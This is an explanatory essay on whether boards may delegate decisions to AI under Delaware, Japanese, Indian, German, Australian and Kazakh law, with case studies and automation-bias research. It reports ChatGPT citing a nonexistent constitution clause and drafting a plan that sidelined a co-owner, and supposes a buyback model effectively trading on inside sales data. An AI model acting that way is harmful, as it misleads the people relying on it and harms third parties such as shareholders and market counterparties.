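In *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard* (2024), the Court of Chancery held that directors had to approve at least an "essentially complete" merger agreement. In January 2022, directors of the video-game company Activision had approved a draft agreement to sell it to Microsoft for $68.7 billion. The draft lacked the disclosure letter, which lists exceptions to the seller's promises, and the charter of the company that would survive the merger. It also left open whether Activision could pay dividends before the sale closed, a question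 the board delegated to a committee. A Swedish pension fund sued, and the court let the case go ahead.

Many other boards had approved drafts in a similar state, and the legislature acted within months. A new section 147, which took effect on 1 August 2024 according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*, allows a board to approve an agreement in "substantially final" form. Under the bill's official explanation, a draft is substantially final if its material terms are either written down or can be determined from other information the directors have.

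Section 147 would help a company whose software completes the schedules after the board meets, but it would not clearly help if the software were still negotiating the price, because the directors could not work out that price from the information they had.

### The Moelis litigation

Moelis & Company is an investment bank that Ken Moelis founded in 2007 and took public in April 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company made an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of action. They included borrowing more than $20 million, issuing shares with 3% of the votes, adopting a budget, paying a dividend and agreeing to a merger. By early 2024 he owned about 6.5% of the equity but held 40.4% of the votes. An investor who had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023, arguing that the agreement violated section 141(a).

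The company argued that every contract limits a board, so if this agreement was unlawful, every loan that restricts dividends was too. Laster rejected that argument in February 2024, writing that courts can tell a governance arrangement from a commercial one and that this agreement had no underlying business deal. He then applied *Abercrombie* and held that the eighteen consents, taken together, were invalid. This was so even though the founder could only block the board's proposals, because "the power to review is the power to decide". Laster also struck down the board's promises to recommend the founder's candidates, to fill vacancies with them and to have no more than eleven seats, but the founder could still name candidates.

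On this reasoning, a board that needed a risk model's clearance before almost any action would also have a legal problem, even if the model never proposed actions.

Companies had signed many such agreements, and the legislature again intervened. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company make these contracts with current or prospective shareholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a), provided it receives at least the minimum consideration its board sets. A clause is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter or would be unlawful in a charter. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the section also covers older agreements, except those already in litigation. The section does not cover a contract with a software supplier unless the supplier signs as a shareholder.

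The new section did not apply to the Moelis suit because the suit was already under way, so the appeal continued. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without ruling on whether the agreement violated section 141(a). Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* sets out the reasoning, which depends on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act never has legal effect and cannot be repaired, while a voidable act is effective until a court annuls it, and the company can ratify or defend it.

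Laster had treated provisions that violated section 141(a) as void. The Supreme Court instead asked whether the challenger had shown that the company had no lawful way to get the same result. Moelis & Company could have put the provisions in its charter, so even if they violated section 141(a), they were only voidable.

That allowed a defence called laches, which bars a claim after unreasonable delay. The court held that the claim arose when the company signed the agreement in 2014, and it used the three-year limit for comparable lawsuits as a guide. The investor had waited almost nine years. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement, Finding Belated Facial Challenge* that the court presumed such a delay had harmed the company.

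When he approved a settlement over a similar agreement on 30 June 2026, in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) wrote that it was hard to see how *Abercrombie* and the cases that followed it could remain good law, at least as written. The Supreme Court had just reversed him, and his argument is about whether a violation is void. The Court did not rule on the separate question of what counts as a violation, so directors would be unwise to assume that they may now give up their own judgement.

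CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* identifies advantages in the stricter rule that the Supreme Court rejected. The rule was easy to explain and apply, and it discouraged lawyers from drafting doubtful terms in the hope that nobody would sue in time, which is a real temptation if three years without a lawsuit can protect an unlawful delegation.

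### What "voidable" would mean for a delegation to software

Suppose the hypothetical company is incorporated in Delaware, and its board resolves to make whatever acquisitions its system selects. If the resolution is voidable, the purchases stand unless a court annuls them. A shareholder has about three years to challenge the resolution itself. In Moelis, the court gave weight to the company's disclosure of the agreement in its prospectus and later filings. A board resolution about software may never become public, which would give a shareholder who sues late a better excuse for the delay.

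A shareholder who misses that deadline might still have a claim. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026) distinguishes challenging a provision as written from challenging a particular use of it. The challenger lost because she had sued too late and had not alleged that anyone had used the consent rights. A shareholder of the hypothetical company could point to an actual purchase and to who did what before the company signed.

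However, the resolution is voidable rather than void only if the company could have achieved the same thing lawfully. Section 141(a) lets a charter transfer the board's powers to a "person or persons". Delaware's general definition of a person includes individuals, companies and other associations, and a computer program is none of these. On a strict reading, no charter could give software the board's power to choose acquisitions, so the resolution would be void, and a delay in challenging it would not protect it.

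Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit and regulate the directors' powers, so a charter might forbid any acquisition that the system has not cleared. This would restrict the board without giving its powers to software. A charter might also give the power to the chief executive and require her to follow the system. Laster infers from the Moelis decision that the lawful alternative need only be functionally equivalent. On that view, even the original resolution might be voidable rather than void. Giving software a veto seems more likely to qualify than giving it the power to choose, but Delaware's courts have not decided either point.

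A listed company would need a shareholder vote to add the hypothetical provision to its charter. But the Supreme Court's test treats the company as able to reach the result lawfully even if it never held the vote, and even if shareholders would have refused.

### Lists of matters for the board in Japan and India, and Germany's core tasks

Japan's Companies Act is more specific than Delaware's statute. Article 362(4) forbids a board to leave important business decisions to individual directors, including decisions to buy or sell important assets, borrow large amounts, appoint or dismiss important employees, and set up internal control systems. The article does not define "important". In 1994 Japan's Supreme Court found that shares worth about 1.6% of a company's total assets could count as important assets. The court considered the purpose of holding the shares and the company's past practice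 as well as the shares' value.

Companies that adopt a board structure with nominating, audit and compensation committees can delegate far more decisions to their executive officers. The board must still decide some matters itself, such as the contents of a merger agreement that needs a shareholder vote.

Section 179(3) of India's Companies Act requires the board to exercise certain powers by resolution at a meeting. These include issuing securities, authorising a buyback, approving a merger, entering a new kind of business, and taking over another company or acquiring a controlling or substantial stake in one. The board can delegate only three of the listed powers (borrowing, investing the company's funds, and making or guaranteeing loans), and only to a committee of directors, the managing director, the manager or another principal officer. An automated treasury system is not among these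 permitted delegates, so one of them would have to hold the authority and use the system as a tool.

German law has no comparable list. Section 76(1) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility, and lawyers infer from this that it cannot delegate core management tasks. Lawyers usually count overall planning, coordination, supervision and filling the most senior posts among these tasks. Employees can prepare and carry out these decisions, but the management board must make them. If the same reasoning covers software, a system could prepare a plan for the whole business, but the management board would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

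The $1.5 billion acquisition would go to the board in Japan and India, and to the management board in Germany, even if the company paid entirely in cash. New York's shareholder-vote rule doesn't cover an all-cash deal because it depends on how many shares the buyer issues. Each of the thirty $50 million purchases costs 1% of the buyer's market value, so a Japanese board might be able to treat them individually as unimportant. India's requirement has no minimum size for taking over a company, so the board would have to pass a resolution for each of the thirty, although section 179(3) doesn't prevent it from approving several at one meeting with little thought.

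### Share issues within limits

Legislators have also allowed boards to fix certain decisions beforehand. Under section 152(b) of the Delaware Code (2024), a board can delegate the issuing of shares to "a person or body" if its resolution sets a maximum number of shares, a period for issuing them and a minimum price or other consideration. The delegate decides the rest, but cannot issue shares to itself. Section 157(c) of the Delaware Code (2023) allows similar delegation for options. *Field* had left room for delegation that a statute explicitly permits, and these sections give that permission.

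How well the limits protect shareholders depends on what happens after the board sets them. Suppose the hypothetical company's board authorises 10 million new shares over the next year at no less than $48 each. If the delegate issues them all at $48 while the market price is $50, each existing share is worth:

($5.0 billion + $0.48 billion) ÷ 110 million shares ≈ $49.82

That is a loss of 18 cents a share. But if the market price has risen to $60 and the delegate still accepts $48, the result is:

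($6.0 billion + $0.48 billion) ÷ 110 million shares ≈ $58.91

The loss is now $1.09 a share, or $109 million in total, though the delegate has stayed within every limit. A system told to raise money quickly and accept any price above $48 might not notice that the minimum price was out of date, as a sensible officer would.

The board could avoid this by tying the minimum to the market price, for example at 96% of the previous day's close. Delaware gives companies considerable freedom to do this. Section 151(a) of the Delaware Code lets the terms of shares, such as a dividend rate, depend on outside facts if the charter or resolution makes clear how those facts affect the terms. The facts can be any event, including a decision by any person or body. A similar provision covers resolutions that authorise share issues.

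### A buyback that runs itself

American law prohibits trading on the basis of material information that the public does not have. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade generally counts as being on that basis if the trader was aware of the information when making it. Companies often have such information about themselves, so buying back their own shares is legally risky.

The rule offers a company a defence if it arranged its trades in a binding contract, an instruction or a written plan before it learned the information. The arrangements can specify the amount, price and date of each trade, or include a "written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that works these out. The company can instead give up all influence over the trades, provided that anyone who does influence them is unaware of the information. In every case the company must act in good faith.

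The rule accepts a computer program because the program removes discretion from people who have inside information, whereas the objection in the delegation cases was that the directors had lost their discretion.

Suppose that on 1 March, when it has no inside information, the hypothetical company adopts a plan to spend up to $60 million on its own shares over six months. A program buys shares each trading day according to this formula:

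shares to buy = 2,000 × ($55 − the previous day's closing price in dollars)

At $50, the program buys 10,000 shares for $500,000. At $45, it buys 20,000 for $900,000, and at $55 or more it buys none. For simplicity, assume each purchase takes place at the previous day's closing price.

In May the finance chief learns that profits have collapsed. The company will announce this in ten trading days, and its share price will then fall from $50 to $45. Before the announcement, the program buys another 100,000 shares at $50, paying $500,000 more than they would have cost afterward.

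The finance chief cannot slow the program down without losing the plan's protection. Under amendments the SEC adopted in 2022, changing the amount, price or timing of the trades ends the plan and starts a new one, and that plan gives no protection if the company already knows the bad news when the new plan starts. The company could cancel the remaining purchases, since cancelling is not a trade. But if it cancelled whenever bad news arrived, a court might conclude that it had never adopted the plan in good faith.

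Good news has the opposite effect. If the news will raise the price to $54, the program buys its 100,000 shares for $400,000 less than they would cost after the announcement. The sellers miss that gain, but the company did not use its knowledge against them, because it would have made the same purchases without it.

The $500,000 overpayment comes to half a cent per original share, a modest price for keeping insiders out of the decision. In an acquisition, however, the buyer normally wants to use what it learns along the way, such as what the target's accounts show and how its customers react. If a formula committed the company in March regardless of what it discovered by May, the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

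### Formula, person or body?

Anyone with a calculator could reproduce that formula's results, and the board knew when it adopted the plan how the program would respond to any price. With an AI model, the board might not know this. But the model is still a computer program in the ordinary sense, and if the company fixes the model and its data sources when it adopts the plan, the wording of Rule 10b5-1 appears to cover it. The rule does not require anyone to be able to predict or explain the program's output.

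An adaptive model, which changes as it receives new data, is harder to fit into the rule. The 2022 amendments also treat a change to an algorithm or program as a new plan if it affects the amount, price or timing of trades. Read literally, the amendments could create a new plan each time the model updates itself, including on days when the company has inside information. A more sensible reading would consider who caused the change. Under that reading, updates are part of the original plan if it set out how the model updates and no employee can influence the process, but engineers who retrain the model because they dislike its purchases have changed the plan.

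The model's access to information matters even more. The formula in the example used only the closing price, which is public. A model connected to the company's sales records could detect the collapse in profits before the finance chief did, and stop buying. No person would have used inside information, yet the trades would reflect it. Rule 10b5-1 requires people who influence trades under a plan to be unaware of inside information, but it has no similar condition for programs. A company that relied on this gap would struggle to show good faith. Giving the model only public data would be safer.

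Section 152(b) of Delaware's share-issue provisions allows delegation to "a person or body", but software does not fit the state's general definition of a person, and a body ordinarily means a group of people, such as a committee. An older version of the section, in the Delaware Code (2020), would have accommodated a program more easily, because it let the number and timing of new shares be determined "in the manner set forth in the resolution".

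A board could still use a model without delegating to it if it treated the model's output as an outside fact. The resolution might say that the company will sell new shares each Monday at the price the model produces, within stated limits. The output is an event, and the resolution makes clear how it sets the price, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at it. But this argument could turn almost any delegation into a "fact". Delaware also lets the terms of a merger depend on outside facts, yet the boards in *Jackson* and *Nagy* still could not leave the price to somebody else. The argument is therefore stronger for a routine share issue than for the 24 million shares that pay for an acquisition.

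The board could more simply name the finance chief as its delegate and let her use the model. Section 152(b) clearly permits her to hold the authority. It is less clear whether she would be exercising it if she issued whatever number of shares the model produced.

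## When relying on an automated system becomes delegating to it

A board can have the authority to buy a company for $1.5 billion and vote unanimously to do so, while the outcome depends entirely on the software. The same is true of a finance chief who has the authority to issue shares but issues whatever number a model produces.

One way to tell whether directors have delegated a decision is to keep the facts about the takeover target fixed and imagine that the system had recommended something different. If they would have approved a cash price of $1.2 billion, $1.5 billion or $1.8 billion equally readily, they decided to buy but delegated the price to the system, and they may not have noticed. The difference between the lowest and highest prices is $600 million, or $6 for each of the company's 100 million shares. If the directors would have sent back the $1.8 billion proposal because it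 assumed profit margins that the target had never earned, they were relying on the system, since their own judgement could still change the result.

Courts look at who gave the advice and what the directors did with it, because they cannot observe what the board would have decided if the recommendation had been different.

### Whose advice the statutes protect

Langenbucher explains that Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen outside expert only if they also reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence. Software is not a person, so it cannot qualify as such an expert. The section also protects reliance on the company's own records, so a company might argue that its system's output is a record. That argument is plausible for a bank balance but strained for a forecast of an acquisition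 target's earnings in five years.

Australia's equivalent, section 189 of the Corporations Act, presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption applies only if the advice came from an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a board committee, and the director acted in good faith and made an "independent assessment" of it. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, doubts in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI output qualifies on its own, because the expert must be a person. A banker may use AI to prepare a valuation, but the director may then need grounds for believing that the banker uses it competently. Bell also asks how anyone can independently assess advice if the data and reasoning behind it are unknown.

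Directors who fall outside these sections lose a ready-made defence and have to show in the ordinary way that they took care, but they have not necessarily done anything wrong.

Australian law is stricter about delegation itself. Section 198D lets directors delegate to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and Bell reads this as giving them no power to delegate to AI. If directors delegate to an employee, section 190 keeps them responsible for what the employee does, unless the directors reasonably believed that the employee was reliable and competent and would respect directors' duties. Bell asks whether the employee must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He also asks whether handing a task to an employee who simply has AI do it is, in substance, a forbidden delegation to AI. As a sitting judge, he leaves both questions open.

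Bell is more definite about the business judgment rule. Australia's version requires the director to have made a judgment and to have rationally believed that it served the company. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use the defence, since a belief with no arguable reasoning behind it is not rational. A director could argue with some force that trusting a system with a good record is a form of reasoning when the decision rests on a weekly sales forecast, because the company can compare thousands of predictions with results. The argument is much weaker for a merger, because few companies have made enough of them to know how often the system is right.

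Directors could also go wrong by ignoring AI. Bell quotes the law professor Patrick O'Malley, who expects the protection of the business judgment rule to depend increasingly on whether directors used every AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks expecting a board to search everything available online may be too prescriptive, but he suggests that directors ask themselves whether they have consulted AI where they need it to check their own view.

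### A price that answered a different question

The best-known case of an uninformed board, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), did not involve AI. In September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, which mainly leased railway cars, approved its sale for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a twenty-minute talk from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, but had no valuation study and no time to read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the shares had been trading at about $38.

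The $55 came from calculations of what a buyer could borrow and repay. Nobody had worked out what the company was worth. The directors argued that section 141(e) protected them, but the court said it covers "good faith, not blind, reliance".

A board that uses an automated system will probably have plenty of written analysis. But if the system calculated the highest price that lenders would finance, the directors could still mistake that figure for a valuation. Two hundred pages of supporting analysis would not prevent this unless a director asked what the figure measured.

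### Asking an expert why

German courts expect directors to question even a specialist's advice. In a case Langenbucher describes, a management board followed a law firm's plan for raising capital, and the courts later declared the plan illegal. The directors said they had relied on the lawyers in good faith. The court held that, although the directors were not legal experts, they also had to check whether the advice was plausible given what they themselves knew.

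Langenbucher argues that this kind of check assumes a conversation between people. Her example is a board that wants to know what investors would pay for the company's shares if it listed them. The conventional method estimates the price from the relationship between listed companies' return on equity and their ratio of share price to book value. A director can ask the banker why those companies are comparable. A machine-learning model might draw on hundreds of variables, perhaps including the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. It may predict better, but some of the patterns will be coincidences, and a director who suspects one cannot get an explanation by questioning the model. She concludes that AI is neither an ordinary tool, whose quality a board can check in advance, nor an expert whom it can cross-examine.

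Langenbucher published this in November 2024, and part of it is now out of date. Current systems can set out a valuation line by line, rerun it without a suspicious variable and answer follow-up questions. A director can challenge the growth rate in such a valuation without knowing how the software arrived at it, just as she could challenge an analyst's. Langenbucher's objection still applies to predictions that nobody can break down in this way. It also applies to explanations in words, because the software may give a fluent reason that played no part in producing the number, so the director has to test that reason against something else she knows.

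How much the directors need to understand also depends on how they use the output. If a model suggests a promising antibiotic, Langenbucher thinks a board can treat the chance of error as a business risk and invest anyway. She is less sure that directors own the decision if they have doubts about a candidate for the board but follow an AI system's recommendation to appoint that person because they think the system judges people better than they do.

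### What *Bekier* decided

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI, *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), came from a case the regulator ASIC brought against former executives and directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The case concerned Star's dealings with Suncity, which brought high-spending gamblers to Star's casinos. It also concerned customers' use of China UnionPay cards to fund gambling, which the card company prohibited. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, breached his duties, partly by failing to manage the risks from Suncity and to tell the board about the card problem. The court also found that the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, failed to warn the board properly and was involved in misleading Star's bank.

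The court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* reports that the judge found they would not have known of the two executives' failings. But he did not think they had done well. In the later *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) wrote that he was not endorsing the board's governance by clearing them, and that the outcome reflected the case ASIC had chosen to plead.

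The judge discussed AI because the directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, some of which arrived minutes beforehand. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports his answer that a board can control the information it receives, and that "principled and transparent" use of new technology might relieve some of the overload. He accepted that many directors already use AI to prepare for meetings, and wanted boards to adopt formal policies on it. Shadow AI Watch (2026) quotes his warning against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries not covered by any agreed policy. He wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

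Liability did not depend on whether any director had used AI, so lower courts need not follow the judge's remarks, although other judges may well find them persuasive. The remarks concern tools for reading documents rather than software that picks acquisitions, but a reading tool can also determine the outcome of a vote if its summary leaves out the one alarming paragraph in a 600-page board pack. If every director privately uses the same tool, all of them may miss that paragraph.

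The judge's summary of the settled law, which Bell quotes, is more useful for critical decisions. Directors may rely on management's information and advice without verifying it, unless they know or should know of a reason to doubt it. But they may not let that advice replace their own attention to an important matter that is specifically the board's responsibility. A $1.5 billion acquisition is surely such a matter. If directors cannot simply adopt their own executives' view on it, they could hardly be freer to adopt an automated system's recommendation.

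Boards have been slower to adopt AI policies than individual directors have been to use AI. Shadow AI Watch cites a 2025 survey of American public-company directors in which 50% used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 22% of boards had a formal policy on AI governance or ethics. Bell suggests that boards require management to say when it has used AI in a report or recommendation, how it obtained the output and what it did to verify it.

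### Two plans from ChatGPT

Courts have also dealt with executives and directors who acted on a chatbot's plan. In both cases below, they had a goal before they consulted the chatbot.

Lanmar, an Australian defence consultancy with about 40 employees, had three directors who each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025 two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, became dissatisfied with the third, Drew Landes, and agreed by text message that he might need to go. They then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him. *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* (Cole and Cooper) describes the document it produced, called "HR problem resolution", which treated a director and part-owner as a problem employee. Its steps included diverting business to companies in which Landes had no part, and the last was to make him more of a passive shareholder. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026)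 adds that the chatbot cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution.

Over several months the two directors took control of the company's finances from Landes, kept him out of a major tender and told the bank not to speak to him. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, decided in July 2026, Justice Ashley Black found that they had oppressed his company as a shareholder by shutting him out of management without a reasonable offer for the shares, and by holding back dividends. The directors had not taken legal advice, and Black said ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser", as quoted in Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. He ordered a receiver to sell all the shares in the company, so the directors who followed the plan stood to lose their holdings too.

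In the American case, Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised the sellers up to $250 million more, depending on later revenue. Above a threshold of $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for each further dollar of revenue, up to the cap. It also promised to leave the studio's founders and its head, Ted Gill, in operational control and to dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025 Krafton's base forecast for the extra payment was $191.8 million, because the studio was about to release the sequel to its most successful game.

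Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) gives the Delaware court's account. Kim was already considering dismissals when a colleague warned him that firing the three for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could bring a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT, which also replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At the chatbot's suggestion, he set up a task force to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. He then obtained a strategy in case there was no deal, which included appealing to fans first, locking down the rights to publish the game and preparing material for a legal defence.

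Krafton followed most of these recommendations, and on 1 July it dismissed all three. Bell says the chatbot guided Kim through a course of conduct that included the dismissals. Will attributes less to the chatbot. The summary of the strategy that she quotes does not list firing anyone. When a Krafton executive wrote that a takeover might be easier, Kim answered, "Set a date," and the final step came from that exchange.

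Will ruled that Krafton breached the contract by making the dismissals without valid cause. Her reasoning would have been the same if a consultant had written the plan. She reinstated Gill and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). She left damages for a second phase.

Kim kept going after the software gave him an unwelcome first answer, so he was not just accepting whatever it told him. Drebber and O'Connor did let ChatGPT define their problem, and the mistaken definition caused much of the harm. But they chose the goal, and Black accepted that they probably believed in good faith that Landes was underperforming. The two cases are good evidence that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a lawyer whose advice is unwelcome, but weaker evidence about boards that have no view of their own and adopt the system's recommendation.

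### When a score is the decision

European data-protection law has a test for when relying on an automated system becomes delegating to it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

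The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, applicants would have had no one to ask about the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

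The SCHUFA ruling protects individuals from automated decisions about them and does not govern how a board approves an acquisition. It can still serve as a test of delegation, one that depends less on who signs than on how heavily that person relies on the score. The case also shows that software can decide some outcomes and leave others open, since a bad score nearly always ended a loan application but a good one did not guarantee a loan. Similarly, if a company's system screens 400 possible acquisition targets and shows the board three, the system has rejected 397 of them, however thoroughly the directors debate the rest.

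### How readily people defer

Experiments suggest that training and experience give only limited protection against bad automated advice. In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only sound advice.

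Business decisions show a similar effect. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked Boston Consulting Group consultants which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. They designed the task so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. A current model would probably solve that task, but the result still matters because it shows how often skilled people accepted a plausible wrong answer.

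*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Participants forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia a month ahead, consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, and then forecast it again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse. One share over a short period is a narrow test, and optimism about Nvidia has often been right. The comparison with colleagues is still interesting because a board meeting is supposed to provide discussion among peers.

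People also make the opposite mistake of overruling good advice. Langenbucher cites studies in which people working with AI made worse decisions than the AI would have made alone, and others in which the system's explanations made the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. To prove its independence, a board therefore needs to reject the recommendations that are wrong, not just reject one now and then.

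None of these studies observed directors voting on a real merger. A group might catch what one person misses, or it might settle on the software's answer because that avoids an argument. Bell worries about the second, pointing out that AI could stop directors from deferring to a dominant colleague but lead them to defer to the AI instead.

### One hundred approvals

A board that approves every recommendation an automated system makes may still be reviewing them. If the system makes 100 recommendations over several years and all of them are right, a diligent board would approve all 100.

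How suspicious the record is depends on how often the system errs. Assume that a careful board catches 80% of wrong recommendations and never rejects a right one. If the system is wrong at a rate *e*, and its errors are independent, the chance that this board approves all 100 is:

(1 − 0.8*e*)¹⁰⁰

| The system's error rate | Chance that a careful board approves all 100 | Chance that a board that never objects approves all 100 |
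|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 100% |

If users approve every recommendation from a system that errs one time in twenty, that is strong evidence that nobody is checking its work. It is almost no evidence if the system errs once in a thousand, so approval records become less useful for telling whether users still review the work as the system improves. For acquisitions, the error rate may stay unknown for years.

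Board minutes are only limited evidence of whether directors relied on an automated system or delegated to it. Neely proposes that minutes should let an outsider distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning, which is a sensible standard for an honest board. However, the software that drafts a recommendation can also draft the objections, the replies and a convincing record of the debate.

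Planted errors give better evidence because the testers know which recommendations are wrong. A careful board should catch about four out of five deliberately flawed recommendations. It would approve all five about once in 3,000 tests (0.2⁵), while a board that catches half of all errors would do so about once in 32. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

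A company could test whether its directors catch an automated system's errors by running a rehearsal, with the directors' consent in advance and an outside adviser choosing the errors. Real mergers would provide too few cases, since few boards will consider 100 of them, and the company could not let its board approve a fake one. In a rehearsal, the directors might receive a valuation of $1.5 billion for a target worth $1.2 billion because the system left out $300 million of the target's debt. The adviser would learn little by planting only arithmetic errors, since bad assumptions about customers, costs or competitors ruin acquisitions more often than arithmetic errors do.

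Even diligent directors cannot detect some errors, because they lie in data that the board never sees. The directors' review cannot change the outcome on those points, so in practice they have delegated them to the system. They could regain part of the decision by commissioning a second valuation from people who use different data and have not seen the first.

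## Whether an automated system can be a director or cast a board vote

In most countries, company law requires directors to be natural persons, so a board cannot give an automated system a seat and a vote. The same rule keeps other companies off the board.

### Who may sit on a board

Section 141(b) of Delaware's code requires directors to be natural persons. Germany's Stock Corporation Act applies the same rule to the management board (section 76) and to the supervisory board that appoints it (section 100), and also requires full legal capacity. Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies contains an equivalent rule. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be an individual, as Bana and Julka point out in *The rise of AI board members* (2026). The others may be companies. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but a decade later ministers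 had not brought the ban into force.

Software cannot be a director under any of these laws because it is neither a human being nor a legal entity. Under the British rule, however, software could fill the role indirectly by running a legal entity that holds the seat.

### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from 2014 onwards that software could run a legal entity with no person behind it. He used the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business entity. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they please in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an agreement requiring it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. If the agreement still binds the LLC, the program can in effect own property and sign contracts, although no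 law treats it as a person.

The founder's withdrawal is the weak point because Delaware's LLC statute normally dissolves a company that has no members unless someone arranges a successor, usually within 90 days. Bayern answered that some states may let the agreement override such a rule. Alternatively, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so neither would ever lack one. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that the statutes assume real members and that courts would not let an agreement override that assumption. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted much of Bayern's legal argument but found it alarming, because such companies would suit criminals, and states that compete for company fees would be slow to ban them.

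In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat Nay's 2023 claim that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge, though this does not establish that the law allows it.

If Bayern is right that a program can run an American LLC, the British requirement for at least one human director offers little protection. Suppose a British company's three directors are an accountant and two American LLCs, each run by a valuation program. The accountant satisfies the requirement, but the LLCs can outvote her on every acquisition. The rule ensures that a person can be held responsible, but it doesn't ensure that a person makes the decisions. The same arrangement would fail in a Delaware corporation because the LLCs could not be directors.

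### Kazakhstan's digital director

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds state companies in oil, mining, rail and energy. On 26 September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. The fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director. The fund's public announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), followed on 2 October and described SKAI as having voting rights.

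SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and the board's documents from 2008 onward. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. Its description as "independent" is therefore questionable, because an independent director should not depend on the group that the board supervises.

The government's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), mentions only one contribution from the system. SKAI supplied figures on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. But *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI also "voted on all the items".

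When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited Article 8(1) of the special law that governs it, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, explains that this is a weak defence because Article 8(1) covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. Kazakhstan's general company law applies to the fund unless the special law provides otherwise, and the special law does not do so for eligibility. If the power to elect overrode the eligibility rules, the government could also appoint a company as a director, which the general company law does not allow.

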